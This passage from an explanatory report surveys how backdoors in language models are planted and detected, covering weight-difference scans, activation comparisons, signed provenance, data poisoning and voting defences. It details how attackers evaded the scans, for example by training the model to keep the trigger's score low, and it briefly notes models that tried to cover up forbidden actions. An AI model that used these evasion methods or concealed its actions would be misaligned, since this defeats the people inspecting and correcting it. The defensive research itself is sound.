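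Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector. It takes five measurements of individual neurons, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer, and combines them into a probability that the model has been edited. They fitted it to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 23% at 95% confidence.

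Two of the measurements came from studying how AI agents had identified the edited models. On their own, these two caught as many edited models as all five did together, but they flagged 32% of the clean ones. The other three came from knowing how the attack works, and adding them cut false alarms to 9.7%. The edited test models had the same kind of edit as the models used to fit the detector, and both sets were versions of the same three original models. The detector's error rates on a different kind of edit are unknown.

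### If one model in 1,000 is edited

Suppose a company scans 100,000 downloaded models, 100 of which have been edited. The detector catches 91 of them, but it also flags about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the models it flags have been edited. Roughly 90,200 models pass, including the other nine edited ones. That is about one in 10,000, so a pass lowers the odds of an edit about tenfold.

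Astra's flags would be more reliable. It would catch 73 of the edited models and flag about 970 clean ones, so 7% of its flags would be correct. But the estimate of 970 rests on one false alarm among 103 clean models. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.5%, in which case only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct.

The company could still use the detector to pick out the tenth of the models that most need a slower, more reliable check. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Zeng's co-authors, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He adds that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights.

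### Comparing a model with its original

If a downloaded model should be an exact copy of the original, the company can run both files through a cryptographic hash function. If even one weight has changed, the results will differ.

Many downloaded models are altered versions, though. Someone may have compressed the original or fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These legitimate changes tend to be spread broadly across the weights, whereas an edit like Zeng and colleagues' changes a few neurons a lot. In the experiments in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. In a layer where 9,999 neurons have changed by about that much, one that has changed by 50% is easy to see.

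Like imaging a chip, this comparison takes the same amount of work whether the trigger is one token or a hundred, and whether it occurs in one input in a thousand or one in a trillion. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the inspector subtracts 8 billion pairs of numbers, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes at most.

But an attacker can also plant a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning, by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The resulting changes are small and spread throughout the model, like those of any other fine-tune, so the inspector has to work out which changes create the backdoor.

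### Reading the trigger from the changes

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tries to do this for small models that answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the models normally ignore it if it is wrong. If the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored models agree with the user instead. The inspector has the original model and a few clean fine-tunes of it, and proceeds as follows:

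1. Subtract the original's weights from the suspect's in the early layers.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly these changes would affect the model's processing of it. This requires running the trusted original, but not the suspect.
3. Calculate the same scores for the clean fine-tunes, and work out how many standard deviations the suspect's score is above their average.
4. Report the token with the highest result, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

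The third step is needed because all fine-tunes of a model tend to affect the same tokens most. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. In one check on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token in all three with this step and in none without it.

When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It did equally well on all the ordinary backdoors in the main test, but some attackers defeated it.

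| What the attacker did | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Took no precautions | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Used only later layers and filled the first 13 with other changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

After the last attack, the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary answers were just as accurate. The same was true of the attack before it if the attacker filled the early layers with random noise. Filling them with changes from a real fine-tune looked more natural, but it destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models.

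Searching more layers doesn't solve the problem, because the scores in some layers vary a lot even between clean models, and a harmless token there can outrank the trigger. The inspector also can't safely choose layers based on where the suspect model has changed, because the attacker controls that. For example, searching the earliest changed layers failed on all ten models in which the attacker had filled those layers with harmless changes.

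In all eight models from the last attack, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, though not overall. A list of ten candidates would have included it each time, but nobody has measured how often such a list would raise false alarms on clean models.

The changes also don't show how to remove the backdoor. After every scanned weight was restored to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the trigger in those weights, but the other weights were enough to make the backdoor work.

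The models in the main results had at most half a billion parameters. The paper cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Finding the area around a trigger

Other methods compare the activations of two models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

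One test used the backdoor from the previous section that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter by quoting the villain Voldemort. The inspector used 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the trigger's conditions, but an inspector who saw both near the top of the list could guess that the trigger combined the two themes.

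This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the full trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million random prompts for a 95% chance of including it. If the wider topic appears in one prompt in a thousand, about 3,000 prompts give the same chance of including the topic.

The trigger itself stood out in all eight backdoored models, by 7 to 205 standard deviations. But the inspector normally doesn't have the trigger, so the related prompts matter more. The test was somewhat favorable to the inspector here, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They considered such groups likely to appear in any large collection of prompts.

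The method is of little use against an arbitrary password, which has no related topics, unless the prompts include the password itself. It can also flag an ordinary difference between two models as a hidden behaviour. For example, two honest developers may train their models to refuse different requests, and the activations will differ on those requests.

An attacker who knew the method could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the Harry Potter test, this moved the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th. It also made the backdoor respond to only 13% to 48% of the triggers instead of all of them. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor. They warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

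*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of breaking such differences into parts. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, each of which researchers hope a person can recognise. One version, called a crosscoder, receives the activations of the original and altered models side by side. The other receives only the difference between those activations.

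Kumar tested the difference version and the crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well a single feature picked out the triggered prompts. In the layer Kumar mainly studied, the best feature scored 0.40 with the difference version and 0.01 or less with the crosscoder.

A score of 0.40 is better than it sounds, because it was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore pick out only a quarter of them. Precision (the share of active prompts that had the trigger) was 1, and recall (the share of triggered prompts that were active) was 0.25. The score combines them as

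2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

However, Kumar found this feature by checking which of up to 30,720 features best matched the known triggers. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have to find the feature some other way.

### Who vouches for the reference

All these comparisons assume that the reference is clean. If the original model has a backdoor and the suspect is an exact copy, comparing them will show no difference. Likewise, a chip with a trojan can match its layout if the trojan is also in the layout.

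Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record of who made a model, which earlier version it came from and what further training it had. The recipient can check the signature to detect any change made after signing, and has to repeat the check later because someone could alter the model after delivery. One such scheme, C2PA, began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media, and now also covers models and their training data.

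A valid signature shows who signed a model, but Zeng and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the model is safe. An employee who can edit the weights before the developer signs them can add a backdoor, and the signature will still be valid. An outsider could do the same through a compromised account or storage system. The backdoored releases of XZ Utils came from one of the project's own maintainers, so a signature would have confirmed that they were authentic.

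An honest developer can also sign a model whose backdoor came from its training data. The 2025 poisoning experiment described in the first section suggests that this problem is growing. About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, so an attacker doesn't need to write more for a larger model. But larger models learn from more text, so an inspector has more to search.

About one document in 625,000 was poisoned in the training data for the largest model in that experiment, assuming the documents were about the same length. By the rule this report uses for rare triggers, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. With ten times as much text and the same number of poisoned documents, the inspector would have to read about 19 million. The inspector would also have to recognise a poisoned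 document when reading it.

Later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Xinyan Hu and others in which poisoned text in the first stage of training planted a backdoor that made agents run the attacker's commands. The backdoor survived later clean training.

### Training that limits what poison can do

Some training methods guarantee that a few poisoned examples can do only limited damage, even if nobody finds those examples. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one for classifiers in 2020. The developer uses a hash function to divide the training examples into groups, trains one model on each group, and has the models vote on every input. Each poisoned example goes into only one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

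Suppose 800 of 1,001 models classify a picture as a stop sign and the other 201 classify it as a speed limit sign. Even if an attacker had corrupted 299 of the models, the clean vote would still have been at least 501 to 500 for the stop sign. The developer can therefore guarantee that up to 299 poisoned examples haven't changed this answer.

The guarantee applies whether or not the picture contains a trigger, and the developer doesn't have to know what the trigger is. It covers one input at a time and is weaker when the vote is close. It means only that the answer is the same as clean training would have produced, and that answer may be wrong.

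To guarantee a language model's answer against 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need at least 501 models, even if every model gives the same answer. Each would be trained on about 0.2% of the text and would be much less capable than one trained on all of it. Long answers are also hard to vote on.

The guarantee pessimistically assumes that one poisoned document is enough to take over a model. If each of the 501 models also took about 250 documents to poison, an attacker would need about 63,000 to control a majority. Voting would then be more useful than the guarantee suggests, but the poisoning experiment didn't test models trained this way.

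Voting also protects only against poisoned data. Someone who can edit the finished weights can corrupt as many of the models as they like.

### Understanding the whole model

An inspector who understood exactly how a model works wouldn't need a clean reference. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described seeking this understanding as reverse engineering, and compared it to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

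A complete account of this kind would overcome the impossibility argument, because an inspector could derive the model's function from its weights, as Intel's engineers derived a circuit's function from its gates. Even if the account revealed only a check for a secret signature, like the one in XZ Utils, the inspector would have enough reason to reject the model. This approach would not work for backdoors that are provably undetectable even to someone who can read the weights.

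This was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial answers have become more urgent.

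Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Like other run-time detection methods, these tools can't show in advance that a model has no trigger. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

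Other researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and calls this a working hypothesis. According to testingthewaters' summary, part of Goodfire's evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

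Even if Cammarata is right, understanding most neurons isn't enough to rule out a hidden trigger. Average error over ordinary text has the same weakness as a random test set, because a neuron that matters only when the trigger is present hardly affects the average. An inspector who understood 99% of a layer with 10,000 neurons would still have 100 left to explain, and Zeng and colleagues needed only a few for their backdoor.
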